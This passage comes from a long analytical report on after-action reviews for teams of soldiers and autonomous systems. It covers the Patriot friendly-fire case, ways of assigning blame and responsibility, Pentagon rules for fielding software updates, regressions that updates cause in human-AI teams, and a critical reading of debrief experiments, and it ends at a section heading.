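Patriot's designers had automated many tasks without working out what this left for the operators to do, or whether people could do it. Operational tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the developers never fully fixed this, and the crews' training did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged the Army to trust it without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

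*Machine Failing* goes back further, to a software contract that Raytheon, the Army's supplier, won in 1985. Raytheon developed the software in a fixed sequence, from requirements to design to testing, so by the time soldiers could try it properly, it was too late to change the basic design.

These explanations cover more than the board's list does, but they are harder to test. The board had good grounds for saying that a reply from the Tornado's IFF would have prevented the shooting, but nobody can say that a different contract in 1985 would have done so. Hawley is not a neutral judge either, having argued against relying on Patriot's automatic mode long before the war. But Hawley set out the dangers in a 1992 paper, so this part of the argument can't be hindsight.

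A team reviewing its own mission can reasonably stop tracing a cause when it reaches a decision that somebody can still change, then send the finding to that person. For example, a Patriot crew could not rewrite the classification criteria, but it could report that a descending jet had met them.

### Software that assigns blame

Gratch and Mao (2003), in *Automating After Action Review*, proposed a program to do some of this tracing in large simulations. It would point out key decisions to the facilitator, and software characters that had taken part could use it to answer questions about whom they blamed and why. The program is based on psychologists' accounts of how people judge blame, by considering whether a person caused the outcome, intended it, foresaw it and had a choice.

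In their example, an Army lieutenant is leading a platoon to reinforce another unit when one of the platoon's vehicles injures a civilian. The lieutenant orders a sergeant to send two squads ahead. The sergeant warns that this will split the platoon and suggests sending one, but the lieutenant insists. This leaves the platoon spread too thin to help the civilian in time.

The program, reasoning from the sergeant's point of view, starts with the act that directly split the platoon and works upward:

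1. A squad leader moved the squads. The sergeant had ordered this and the order left no way to avoid the split, so the blame passes to the sergeant.
2. The lieutenant had ordered the sergeant to send two squads, and any way of doing so would split the platoon, so the blame passes to the lieutenant.
3. Nobody had ordered the lieutenant to choose two squads, so the blame stays there.

The program then sets the degree of blame, which is high if the person intended the outcome and low if the person did not foresee it. Here it concludes that the lieutenant *intended* to split the platoon, because the lieutenant insisted on sending two squads and, in the sergeant's version of the plan, sending two achieves nothing except the split. A real lieutenant would probably object, since there could have been a reason the sergeant did not know about, such as a possible ambush.

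The method assumes that everyone communicates sincerely, that the program has the plan with all its alternatives and consequences, and that only one person is responsible. Gratch and Mao say that future versions would have to handle uncertainty and shared responsibility. They illustrate the method with this one example and report no trial with real teams.

A reviewer who applied the method to the Tornado shootdown would probably blame the Patriot crew. No superior had ordered them to fire, and the rules only permitted it, so they had a choice and the tracing would stop at the first step. Their blame would be low because they did not know the target was friendly. But the reviewer would never consider the people who chose the classification criteria, because those people gave the crew no orders.

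Later work can divide responsibility. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed that a cause's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. When the scout stopped on the hill, the false detection of a person would have made a difference only if the radio link had been working. One other thing had to change, so k is 1 and the detection's responsibility is 1/2. The lost link also gets 1/2. If a reply from the Tornado's IFF would have prevented the shooting with nothing else changed, k is 0 and the IFF fault gets 1, as does every other factor that was necessary in the same way.

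The degrees therefore don't have to add up to 1. This helps in a debrief, because people often argue as if more blame for the software must mean less for the crew, or the reverse.

In 2020 Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer used information theory to estimate how much a person contributes to an outcome beyond what the automation already determines. When they applied their model to autonomous weapons, the person's share was often low, even when the person had major functions. Hawley reached a similar view from experience, writing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Before any of these calculations can be done, someone must supply the causes and alternatives, which is the hard part of a review.

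### Learning and accountability

Ruiz says that an after-action review is not for allocating blame. McCarthy, following Leveson, goes further and says that "blame is the enemy of safety." People who expect punishment may hide the information the team most needs.

When someone has died, though, families, courts and commanders have good reason to ask whether anyone was negligent. Answering that requires preserved evidence and formal testimony, which can delay learning. In March 2003 one British tank fired on another near Basra, killing two soldiers. The Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* records that the board of inquiry did not convene until the military police had finished their investigation in May 2004. Other tank crews had no findings from the board during those 14 months. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18.

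The same finding can also have different implications for discipline and for learning. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules and had not been negligent. That settles the disciplinary question, but it is alarming for anyone trying to learn from the error, because it means a crew can follow all the rules and still destroy a friendly jet.

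The U.S. Air Force deals with this conflict by holding two investigations after a serious accident. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the service may not use their confidential statements to discipline anyone. A separate accident board collects evidence for possible discipline and lawsuits and writes a public report. Both boards get the factual evidence, but only the safety board sees the confidential statements.

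Machine logs suit this arrangement because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. A unit could seal one copy of the log after every mission, before anyone knows whether there will be an inquiry, and use another copy for its review.

The log can show to a tenth of a second when an operator pressed a button, but it contains no record of the meeting years earlier at which someone chose the classification criteria. An inquiry that relies on the most precise evidence will therefore tend to trace the error to the operator. To correct for this, the program that buys the machine should keep a history of its important settings, including who chose each one, who approved it, and what tests had shown by then.

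### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation. She calls the operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

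*Machine Failing* offers crude evidence for this from the investigation of the U.S. cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system. Counting names proves little, because a captain decides whether to fire and any such report would mention the captain often. But *Machine Failing* also argues that military operators usually staff investigation boards and avoid examining the design because they don't want to implicate senior procurement officials.

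The Patriot case fits Elish's argument only partly. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who failed to stop the missile after its launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. But Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody. Both the British board and the Defense Science Board also examined causes well beyond the crews' actions.

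The reply to Elish is that someone must remain responsible. If every accident is blamed on "the system," nobody has to answer for it, and commanders may take more risks with machines than they would with people. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also requires the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI make its personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. Neither document gives an investigator a way to divide responsibility between an operator and a software company.

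Hawley's experience suggests that such requirements can become a formality. Air and missile defense systems had long operated under a rule of "positive human control," but nobody clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

Reviewers can record who was responsible without deciding on punishment. For each decision that mattered, they can note which office or crew position made it and whether the people there had the authority, time and information to choose differently. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but it had a minute at most and very little information. The people responsible for the classification criteria had years, and tests had already shown that the system could misclassify what it detected.

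## Turning findings into training and software changes

The team that missed the truck at the junction can act on some causes much faster than others. The operator can watch the junction more closely on the next run. The alert threshold stays at 0.50 until someone with the authority changes it and someone tests the new value and loads it onto the vehicle. If the detector needs to improve, developers have to collect pictures of similar trucks, retrain the network and test it again, and the crew may meet the same error many times in the meantime.

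A crew's lesson helps only that crew unless someone teaches it to others, and people forget. A software change takes longer to make, but it can reach every vehicle in a fleet and stays in place. A bad change can spread and persist in the same way.

People may also gain less from practice when their partner is a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), human-only teams benefited more from experience than teams with an AI member. The "AI" was a hidden human expert, so slow software updates can't explain the difference. It may come from how people treat a partner they think is a machine.

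### From a finding to a fielded change

Two Pentagon documents govern much of this process in the United States. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not unarmed platforms. The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since September 8, covers nearly all of the department's software except what it still funds as research or prototyping.

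The table combines their rules with a typical division of work between a unit and the program office that buys and maintains its equipment. Individual programs may divide the work differently.

| Step | What has to happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The unit sends the finding with the log and the software version | Unit leader |
| Choose | Someone picks a remedy | Commander for the crew's procedures; program office for the machine |
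| Build | Developers change a setting, rule, display or model | Development team, within security and design limits |
| Test | Testers repeat old tests and add new ones | Program's testers; the Pentagon's test director can require more for weapons |
| Approve | An official accepts the remaining risk | Program's approving official; three senior officials for some autonomous weapons |
| Distribute | Units load the new version and crews learn it | The military service |

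How much testing a change needs depends on what it does. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational test, the directive requires further testing of any change to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers also check whether the change adds new operating states. Lowering an armed scout's alert threshold adds none, but a new mode in which the robot drives closer to inspect a doubtful detection adds a state and changes how the robot switches between existing ones. For a change like the new mode, the test director may order a new test of the whole system.

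An autonomous weapon needs a new review by senior Pentagon officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review because of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, don't need this review. Whether a changed weapon needs review therefore depends largely on how it is defined, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

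The offices involved may also change. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems in July 2026.

Neither document sets a deadline for correcting a fault. The directive requires tests before fielding to show that people can reprogram a weapon in time to correct unintended behavior. The 2026 instruction calls for rapid feedback from users and for decisions at "the lowest practical level." This approach suits a change to a setting, which a small team can check with automated tests. A retrained network is harder to check quickly because nobody can read the change line by line, and retraining may also affect behavior in situations very different from the one that prompted it.

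### Choosing what to change

The missed truck could lead to any of these remedies. The times and costs are rough judgments.

| Remedy | Speed | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew procedure: look at the junction camera every 30 seconds | Next run | Operator's attention on every mission | The operator forgets, or misses something on the other camera |
| Restriction: don't let the robot watch a junction alone at dusk | Same day | Soldiers have to do the job | Exposes soldiers; may outlast its reason |
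| Interface: show doubtful detections as gray marks, without an alarm | Weeks | Some development and training | Clutter that operators learn to ignore |
| Software setting: lower the threshold to 0.40 | Days to weeks | Little development, some testing | More false alarms everywhere |
| Software retraining: improve the detector | Months | New pictures, labels and tests | New errors where the old version was reliable |

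A commander can usually restrict a machine faster than anyone can extend what it does. The directive requires senior approval for certain uses and modifications of a weapon, but not for using it less.

A crew procedure can be the quickest remedy, but it requires attention on every mission from people who are already busy. It makes most sense as a stopgap while developers work on a more durable fix.

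The team can estimate the effect of a new threshold from old recordings if the log kept detections too weak to trigger an alert. Suppose the software marked 41 of 60 vehicles at a threshold of 0.50, with 12 false alarms. At 0.40 it would have marked 49, with 70 false alarms. The operator would get 58 more false alarms for 8 more vehicles, or about 7 for each additional vehicle. The change may be worthwhile on a road where the enemy is expected, but it may not be on a quiet supply route.

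### Learning directly from missions and debriefs

Researchers have proposed ways for software to do more of this work. Davis and Schleisman (2024), in *Integrating Episodic and Semantic Memory in Machine Teammates*, describe a machine that stores past missions as *episodes* and tracks what changed between them. Their episodes are 120-second stretches of simulated air-ambulance helicopter flights. A program uses measures such as heading error and sudden changes of speed to place similar flights close together on a map, then groups the flights into clusters, each representing a kind of performance.

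An *intervention* links one cluster to another. Suppose a machine's flights fall in cluster 8 because it changes speed too abruptly in crowded airspace. Developers retrain its controller on more flights in crowded airspace, and its later flights fall in cluster 15. The system stores the link from 8 to 15 and the intervention's name. The next time a machine's flights fall in cluster 8, the system can predict the effect of the same retraining and show it to human teammates before anyone retrains the machine.

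Davis and Schleisman trained the map on 100,000 flights and simulated 1,000 instances of training, each over 50 new episodes. On average, the predicted position on the map was less than one cell from the actual one, and a typical cluster covered about 33 cells. But the interventions were synthetic, and they had specified how each would move a machine from one kind of performance to another. The test therefore shows that the system can recover effects built into a simulation, but not that real retraining has such regular effects. No crew used the system in a review.

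A unit could still use one idea from the proposal with a spreadsheet. It would list each change between the missions that came before and after it, so that someone could look up what happened the last time a team tried the same remedy.

Gu and colleagues suggest having a language model read the transcript of a person's debrief questions to the group's After-Action Explanation tool and then revise the agent's policy, the rules by which it chooses actions. The model might edit the policy directly if it is a readable decision tree. For a neural network, it could write a *reward function*, a formula that scores behavior, which developers would use to retrain the network. This was a plan for future work, and no published version appears to exist.

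Language models program much better now than they did in 2024, so making the edit may no longer be the hard part. But a transcript is a poor specification for the edit. Someone who asks why the agent kept chopping wood may want it to stop, or may only want an explanation. The tool's explanation may also have been wrong, in which case the edit would fix something that didn't cause the behavior.

Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a new instruction requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. It also bars developers from putting non-public code into AI services that the Pentagon hasn't approved. A reviewer can read both an edited branch of a decision tree and a reward function, but reading the reward function doesn't reveal everything the retrained network will do.

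Little research covers this stage. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found that most dealt with roles and coordination, while long-term team improvement remained "significantly underexplored." No study published by December 2026 appears to have followed a finding from a manned-unmanned military team's debrief through to a software change and then examined how that change affected later missions.

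### Fixing one incident too well

A threshold of 0.44 would have caught the truck that the software rated at 0.45, but there is no other reason to choose that number. Engineers call this *overfitting*: a change fits one case so closely that it does little good in others, or does harm.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how easily people miss this. The study's 280 participants, recruited online, watched an agent cross a small grid with colored balls to collect or avoid and lava to stay out of, and corrected its moves over five rounds. After each round, a program searched a set of ready-made policies for the one that best matched the corrections.

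One group received every update automatically. The updates raised the agent's score in 74 percent of comparisons on the board where the person had given feedback, but in only 65 percent when the researchers averaged over 18 boards. About a third of the updates therefore did not improve the agent's average score, even though people had corrected real mistakes.

The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose one. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, and another saw them on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest score difference chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for those who saw the board they had just corrected.

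In a debrief, the natural way to demonstrate a fix is to replay the mission that went wrong. This can help, since people who saw the familiar board were better at recognizing an improvement there, but it can also make a harmful update look like a success. The crew should also see the new version on a mission where it behaves very differently from the old one. Asking people which demonstration they prefer won't show which works better, because all the groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw.

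Choosing a board was easy in the experiment because the program had both versions' scores for every board. A developer of military software would need a good set of recorded or simulated missions and an agreed way to score them. Crews could help by nominating missions that went well, in which a fix should not change how the software behaves.

### How a more accurate machine can hurt the team

An update that improves the machine's performance overall can still make the team perform worse. Suppose a crew has learned that its software misidentifies vehicles in dust, so the crew checks every detection made in dust and trusts the rest. A new version makes half as many errors, but most of them occur in clear daylight, when the crew doesn't check.

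| In 100 cases | Old software | New software, crew not told | New software, crew briefed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software errors | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Errors where the crew checks | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Errors the crew catches | 9 | 1 | 4.5 on average |
| Errors left | 1 | 4 | 0.5 on average |

The software's accuracy rises from 90 to 95 percent, but the team's falls from 99 to 96. The last column shows the result if the briefed crew checks in the right places and still catches nine errors in ten. The team would then be more accurate than before, though the crew may have to spend more time checking.

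In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect with online workers who judged whether boxes were defective. An AI assistant suggested answers and was right 80 percent of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, but earned nothing for doing so. Always accepting the assistant's answer would have earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which boxes it got wrong, such as blue squares.

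Halfway through the 150 boxes, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85 percent. When the update only removed errors, the teams' scores improved. When it also introduced errors on boxes where workers had learned to trust the assistant, the teams did worse than those with no update. Their performance steadied as they learned the new pattern of errors, but they found out after every box whether they had been right, whereas a crew may not learn for weeks that its software missed a truck.

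Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. In the dust example, the old version was right in 90 cases and the new one fails in 4 of them, so the score is 86/90, or about 96 percent. Despite this high score, the errors left over have quadrupled. The score counts all cases equally, but the damage came from the few that the crew had stopped checking.

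They also define a narrower standard, under which an update must add no errors in the cases where a particular user trusts the machine. Developers rarely know which cases those are, but they can find out in a debrief, because the log records when operators checked the video and the operators can explain why.

Ordinary retraining does not protect compatibility. In one of the paper's tests, a program that predicted deaths in hospital became more accurate after training on 5,000 examples instead of 200, yet its compatibility score was only 40 percent. Bansal and colleagues propose training the new version to minimize

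L + λD

where L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much the extra penalty counts. Raising λ cost little accuracy at first and more later. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting the penalty to each user, with gains that varied widely between users. Individual versions would be awkward for a military fleet, where several crews may share one vehicle.

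Later work uses the term *negative flip* for an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in updates to language models and reduced them with a different training method. They were more common when the new version was only slightly better overall, so small improvements may be the least worthwhile updates for a crew that knows the old version well. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that would predict which answers would flip and found none that worked universally. Developers therefore have to run both versions on the same cases and compare the results.

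*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes other defenses, such as capping the rate of negative flips during training, or keeping the old model and choosing between its answer and the new one's in each case. A robot with enough computing power could run both versions for a while and alert the operator when they disagree. Nobody appears to have tried this with a mixed team, and it would give the operator more alerts.

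### Briefing crews on each new version

The directive requires the services to certify that operators of autonomous weapons have been trained, and to review that training periodically. These reviews could easily fall behind software that changes every few weeks. Bansal and colleagues note that frequent retraining takes time experts may not have, and that developers often can't summarize an update in terms people understand.

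A short briefing for each version is still worth trying. The developers can run both versions on recorded missions and list the negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Someone who knows the crew's work can then sort them by conditions a soldier would recognize. A crew can act on "It now misses white trucks in low sun" but not on a list of 40 image numbers. If nobody can find a pattern, the crew should treat the robot as unfamiliar and check it more widely until results accumulate.

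The briefing should also cover what the crew can stop doing. In the dust example, nine of the ten old errors no longer occur, but a crew that hears only about the new ones will keep checking every detection in dust. The commander may decide that these checks are still worthwhile, but the crew shouldn't continue them just out of habit. The expected-behavior sheet needs updating at the same time.

Loading a new software version onto a few vehicles first limits the damage if it is faulty, but it leaves two versions in use. A pilot who takes over an uncrewed jet in mid-mission might then expect the wrong behavior, so the handover should include the jet's software version.

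### Lessons that nobody applies

Many findings never get as far as a briefing. Patriot's developers, for example, never fully fixed the misclassifications that its operational tests had revealed.

A common response is to store findings better. Feeney, Salter and colleagues (2011), in *Joint Measurement Operations Controller (JMOC)*, added a tool for recording observers' notes to the Joint After Action Review Repository Library, a set of programs that gathered data from military exercises. They had first planned the tool for observers at a joint training command, but interviews suggested that barriers to adoption would limit its benefits there. Engineers and trainers who worked with the repository liked the tool. Their approval is evidence that the tool made recording easier, but it does not show that units changed anything because of what the tool stored.

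The 2026 instruction goes further for problems found in testing. Developers must document them, rank them in their list of pending work, and track each one until they have fixed it. Findings from a crew's debrief could go on the same list. Each entry should name one responsible person and give a decision date, any temporary procedure the crew is following, and the result that would count as a fix.

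For the missed truck, that result might be that the software marks at least 27 of the next 30 vehicles that pass at dusk. The entry should stay open until missions have recorded those 30 vehicles, even if the new version was released months earlier. If the program office decides against a change, it should tell the crew why, since people who never hear back have little reason to report the next problem. When a fix works, someone has to cancel the temporary procedure, or the operator will keep checking the junction camera every 30 seconds when it's no longer needed.

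## Testing whether a review improves the next mission

Counting the vehicles that pass at dusk can show whether a software fix worked, but it is harder to tell whether the review itself helped, because crews also improve with practice. If a crew scores 60 on one mission and 70 on the next, with a review in between, the review may account for all ten points or none of them. To find out, researchers need to compare the crew with others that get the same practice without a review.

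Many experiments have made this comparison with human teams, but no study published by December 2026 appears to have made it with a team of people and robots.

### What experiments on human teams found

In a meta-analysis titled *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results from 46 samples, with a total of 2,136 individuals and teams. They measured the effect of a debrief as *d*, the difference between the average scores with and without a debrief, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). The average *d* was 0.67, and the debriefs lasted about 18 minutes.

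They call this a 25 percent improvement, but their percentages match changes in rank. Someone who would have outperformed 50 percent of the comparison group now outperforms 75 percent of it. The score itself may rise much less. If gunnery crews average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a d of 0.67 adds 6.7 points, or just under 10 percent.

Three of the samples had very large effects, with d between 2.83 and 4.71. One came from the Navy research on guided team self-correction. Without these three, the average effect falls to 0.54, which is still a useful gain for a short meeting. But the outliers matter a great deal in judging which kinds of debrief work best.

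| Type of debrief | d, all samples | d, without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Team debrief, judged by the team's performance | 1.20 (10 samples) | 0.55 (8 samples) |
| Team debrief, judged by individuals' performance | 0.41 (6) | 0.41 (6) |
| With a facilitator | 0.75 (34) | 0.53 (31) |
| Without a facilitator | 0.25 (2) | 0.25 (2) |
| With video or other multimedia aids | 0.66 (33) | 0.53 (31) |
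| Without such aids | 0.62 (6) | 0.62 (6) |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli conclude that team debriefs work best when researchers measure the team's performance, but most of that advantage disappears when two of the outliers are removed. The case for using a facilitator depends on a comparison with only two samples that didn't have one. Video and other aids made almost no difference.

The average d was also higher where researchers used people's ratings of performance (1.07) than where they used objective measures (0.58). Raters who know which teams had a debrief may expect those teams to do better. Many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random, so some of the debriefed teams might have improved more even without a debrief.

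A later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a larger average effect (d = 0.79). The Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates the quality of this evidence as fairly low because the analysis did not examine how much effects varied between studies, and it found mixed results when checking for publication bias, which arises when journals publish successful experiments and failed ones go unpublished.

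QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, reports that Keiser and Arthur found reviews worked particularly well when they included an objective record, such as a video. Team reviews worked better when the team led its own, while individual reviews worked better when an expert led them, in which case a recording mattered less. The amount of structure made no difference. Much of this conflicts with the earlier meta-analysis, so neither study is a firm basis for choosing a format.

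In *The Comparative Effect of Subjective and Objective After-Action Reviews on Team Performance*, Villado and Arthur (2013) had 47 four-person teams practice a complex task. Some teams reviewed their performance from a recording, some from memory, and some not at all. Both kinds of review led to better performance, more confidence in the team, more open communication and more cohesion than no review, but neither improved the teams' knowledge of the task. The two kinds did not differ significantly on any of these five measures.

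Recordings could still be useful despite this result. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 16 teams, enough to reliably detect a difference of about one standard deviation but not a moderate one. The safer conclusion is that a team without a recording should still hold a review.

Some evidence also applies to crews that can't meet in one place. In *The comparative effectiveness of distributed and colocated team after-action reviews*, Jarrett, Glaze and colleagues (2016) assigned 492 people to 123 four-person teams. Some teams held their reviews together, some held them at a distance, and some held none. Teams that held reviews performed better than teams that didn't.

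### Whether the benefit lasts

Most of these experiments tested people soon after training, but a crew may not work with its robot again for months. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022) trained 84 students to escape from a burning office building in a computer simulation. After each of four practice sessions, 44 of them spent ten minutes in a review, while the other 40 read unrelated passages and answered questions about them. About 12 weeks later, everyone had to escape from a simulated burning hotel.

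| Average score | With reviews | Without reviews |
|---|---|---|
| First session, before any review | 939 | 760 |
| Last practice session | 1,407 | 1,293 |
| First session after 12 weeks | 1,301 | 1,271 |

The review group happened to start 179 points ahead, but its lead had shrunk to 114 by the end of practice. Over the 12 weeks, the review group lost 106 points and the other group lost 22. The study found no significant effect of the reviews on how much people forgot or how quickly they relearned.

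Yet students who had reviews rated their own learning higher after every session than students who did not, with final ratings of 4.90 and 4.47 out of 5. A unit that asked only whether people found the review useful would have judged it a success.

An earlier experiment with anesthetists was slightly more encouraging. Muñoz and colleagues report that those who had a review after a simulated emergency scored 3.5 percent higher six to nine months later, while a comparison group's scores did not change. The study included only one practice session, so more reviews might have had a larger effect.

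### Why human results may not carry over

Part of the benefit of a team review may come from all the teammates changing how they work. In a mixed team, only the people change until somebody updates the software, so a review could help each person as much as it would in an all-human team and still improve the team less.

A crew that agrees on a wrong explanation for a robot's behavior may learn to expect the wrong thing from it on the next mission, which could make the review worse than no review.

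Video may also be less informative. *Post-Training Feedback*, a study of team-led and instructor-led debriefs, describes recordings as well suited to communication and decision-making but less useful for skills such as working with automation, because a camera may not capture the instruments well. Modern logs and screen recordings solve much of this problem, but the research gives little guidance on how to use them. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (2024) covered 91 studies and found that nearly all used technology, mostly to run the task itself. Technology helped provide feedback in only about half of the after-action reviews.

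Some benefit may also carry over, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found about the same average effect for individuals as for teams. People can evidently learn from a debrief without a teammate who learns too. Someone who supervises two robots alone may be in much the same position as a trainee with a simulator. It is unclear whether that person learns enough about the robots to work with them better.

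### The Virtual Spectator Interface experiment

The experiment by Dallas and colleagues in 2025 comes closest to answering this. Their Virtual Spectator Interface (VSI) replays a simulated mission and adds three kinds of information to the picture:

- An overlay displays the person's steering, throttle and braking, the objects they flagged, and each time they took control from the robot or returned it.
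- Colored outlines show the robot's state. Green means that it is driving itself, orange that it is slowing, red that it has stopped, and cyan that a person has control. Objects have a green outline if someone has flagged them and a red one if not.
- Colors on the road and its obstacles show where the robot may need help. Green marks obstacles it can handle alone, yellow marks places that call for caution, and red marks places where it will stop and wait.

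The researchers recruited 66 people, with an average age of about 24, at two universities in Michigan. Each person supervised two simulated ground vehicles that drove themselves along separate routes over rough terrain. At the most serious hazards, a vehicle stopped and signaled for help, and the person had to drive it past the hazard with a steering wheel and pedals. At milder hazards, it slowed down, and the person could take over to save time or leave it alone.

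The vehicles also searched for yellow cars. When a vehicle detected an object, it paused for five seconds and decided whether to flag it. It often could not distinguish a yellow car from a red or blue one, so the person had to correct its mistakes. To keep everyone busy, the researchers also had participants count people, bags, barrels and other objects in still pictures.

The simulation paused five times in each trial so that participants could answer three questions about each vehicle: what was happening, what it meant, and what would happen next. Their answers gave a situation awareness score of up to 30.

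After the first trial, each person reviewed four events from their own mission in one of three formats. One group saw the VSI, another watched an ordinary screen recording, and the third had only a verbal description. Dallas and colleagues included a verbal explanation of the correct action in all three formats, so the experiment tested what pictures added to that explanation. Everyone then did a second trial on a new map.

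The average performance score rose from 8.7 to 10.4, and average awareness rose from 22 to 24. This table gives the average improvement in each format. The last row is the probability of differences at least this large if all three formats were equally good.

| Format | Performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| VSI | 24% | 19% |
| Screen recording | 16% | 9.7% |
| Verbal description only | 20% | 20% |
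| p-value | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The differences could easily be due to chance. People who only listened gained as much awareness as people who saw the new display. The paper's abstract reports that the VSI improved awareness more than the other formats did, but these averages contradict that.

The robots may have been too simple for the display to matter. They responded to each kind of hazard according to a fixed rule that an experimenter could explain in one sentence. A robot that fails only in certain combinations of dust, light and distance would be much harder to describe, so a replay might help more.

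The sessions also differed from most after-action reviews in that the experimenter told people what they should have done, and nobody had to work out why a robot had behaved as it did. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli exclude sessions in which a coach simply tells people how to improve, because their definition of a debrief requires active learning. Dallas and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference by calling their sessions "training reviews."

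### What the overall improvement shows

The rise from 8.7 to 10.4 can't be credited to the reviews, because everyone had a review. Dallas and colleagues say people may have become more familiar with the simulator. The second map may also have been easier. Everyone drove the maps in the same order, and a vehicle that never stopped would have needed 783 seconds for the first and 552 for the second. The researchers subtracted these times, but that doesn't correct for differences in how hard the hazards were.

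The performance score is hard to interpret because the printed formula adds the time a person lost, which should be low, to the number of correct decisions about objects, which should be high. An average of 8.7 suggests that the researchers converted the times to points first, but they do not explain how.

The statistics also contain several apparent errors:

- The test that compares the two trials has 130 degrees of freedom. (This number reflects how many independent observations a test uses.) A paired test on 66 people has 65. The figure of 130 is right for two separate groups of 66, so the researchers seem to have treated the same people as two groups.
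- The paper divides participants into groups of 28 and 32, which add up to 60. The test on the second group implies 38 people, which would restore the total of 66, so 32 is probably a misprint.
- If the formats had 22 people each, the printed averages and standard deviations for performance would produce an F statistic of about 0.3, but the paper prints 1.01. The standard deviation for the verbal group is 48, and 18 would fit much better.

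The first error probably makes the improvement look less certain than it was. A paired test would have removed consistent differences between people. If awareness scores in the two trials had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the paired test would give a t-value of about 2.8 instead of the printed 1.96. That would be clear evidence that awareness rose, but it would not show that the reviews caused the rise.

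### The people who started with low awareness

Dallas and colleagues looked separately at the 28 people whose awareness was below average in the first trial. In this group, awareness rose by 72 percent with the VSI, 22 percent with the screen recording and 42 percent with the verbal description. They conclude that the VSI is more effective for people who start with low awareness.

The evidence for this is weak. The p-value was 0.10 for the difference between the three formats and 0.08 for the closest comparison, between the VSI and the screen recording. Both are above the usual limit of 0.05. The 28 people were divided among three formats, so each average describes only about nine people. The researchers also made this comparison after finding nothing in the main one, and dividing the same data in enough ways will eventually produce a promising group by chance.

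Choosing people by their first score creates another problem, called *regression to the mean*. Some people score badly because they know little, and others because they had a bad day. Those who had a bad day will usually do better next time, whatever happens in between. Suppose someone who typically scores 22 out of 30 gets 16 in the first trial and 22 in the second. The score has risen 38 percent, although the person has learned nothing. Percentages exaggerate the effect for people with low first scores, because the same six points would be only 25 percent for someone who started at 24.

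Regression to the mean should raise the low scorers' results in all three formats, so it doesn't by itself explain why the VSI group gained most. But with nine people in each format, one group could easily have included more people who scored low the first time because of bad luck.

The overall average is another reason for doubt. If about nine of the 22 people in the VSI group started low and improved by 72 percent, the other 13 must have become about 18 percent worse on average for the whole group to improve by only 19 percent. Either the display confused people who already understood the robots, or high scorers fell back toward their usual level just as low scorers rose toward theirs. The second explanation is simpler because it doesn't require the display to have had any effect.

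A sounder analysis would keep all 66 people, adjust each person's second score for the first, and test whether the VSI's advantage shrinks as the first score rises. Running two missions before the review would also help, since few people would have bad luck on both.

### How many people a comparison needs

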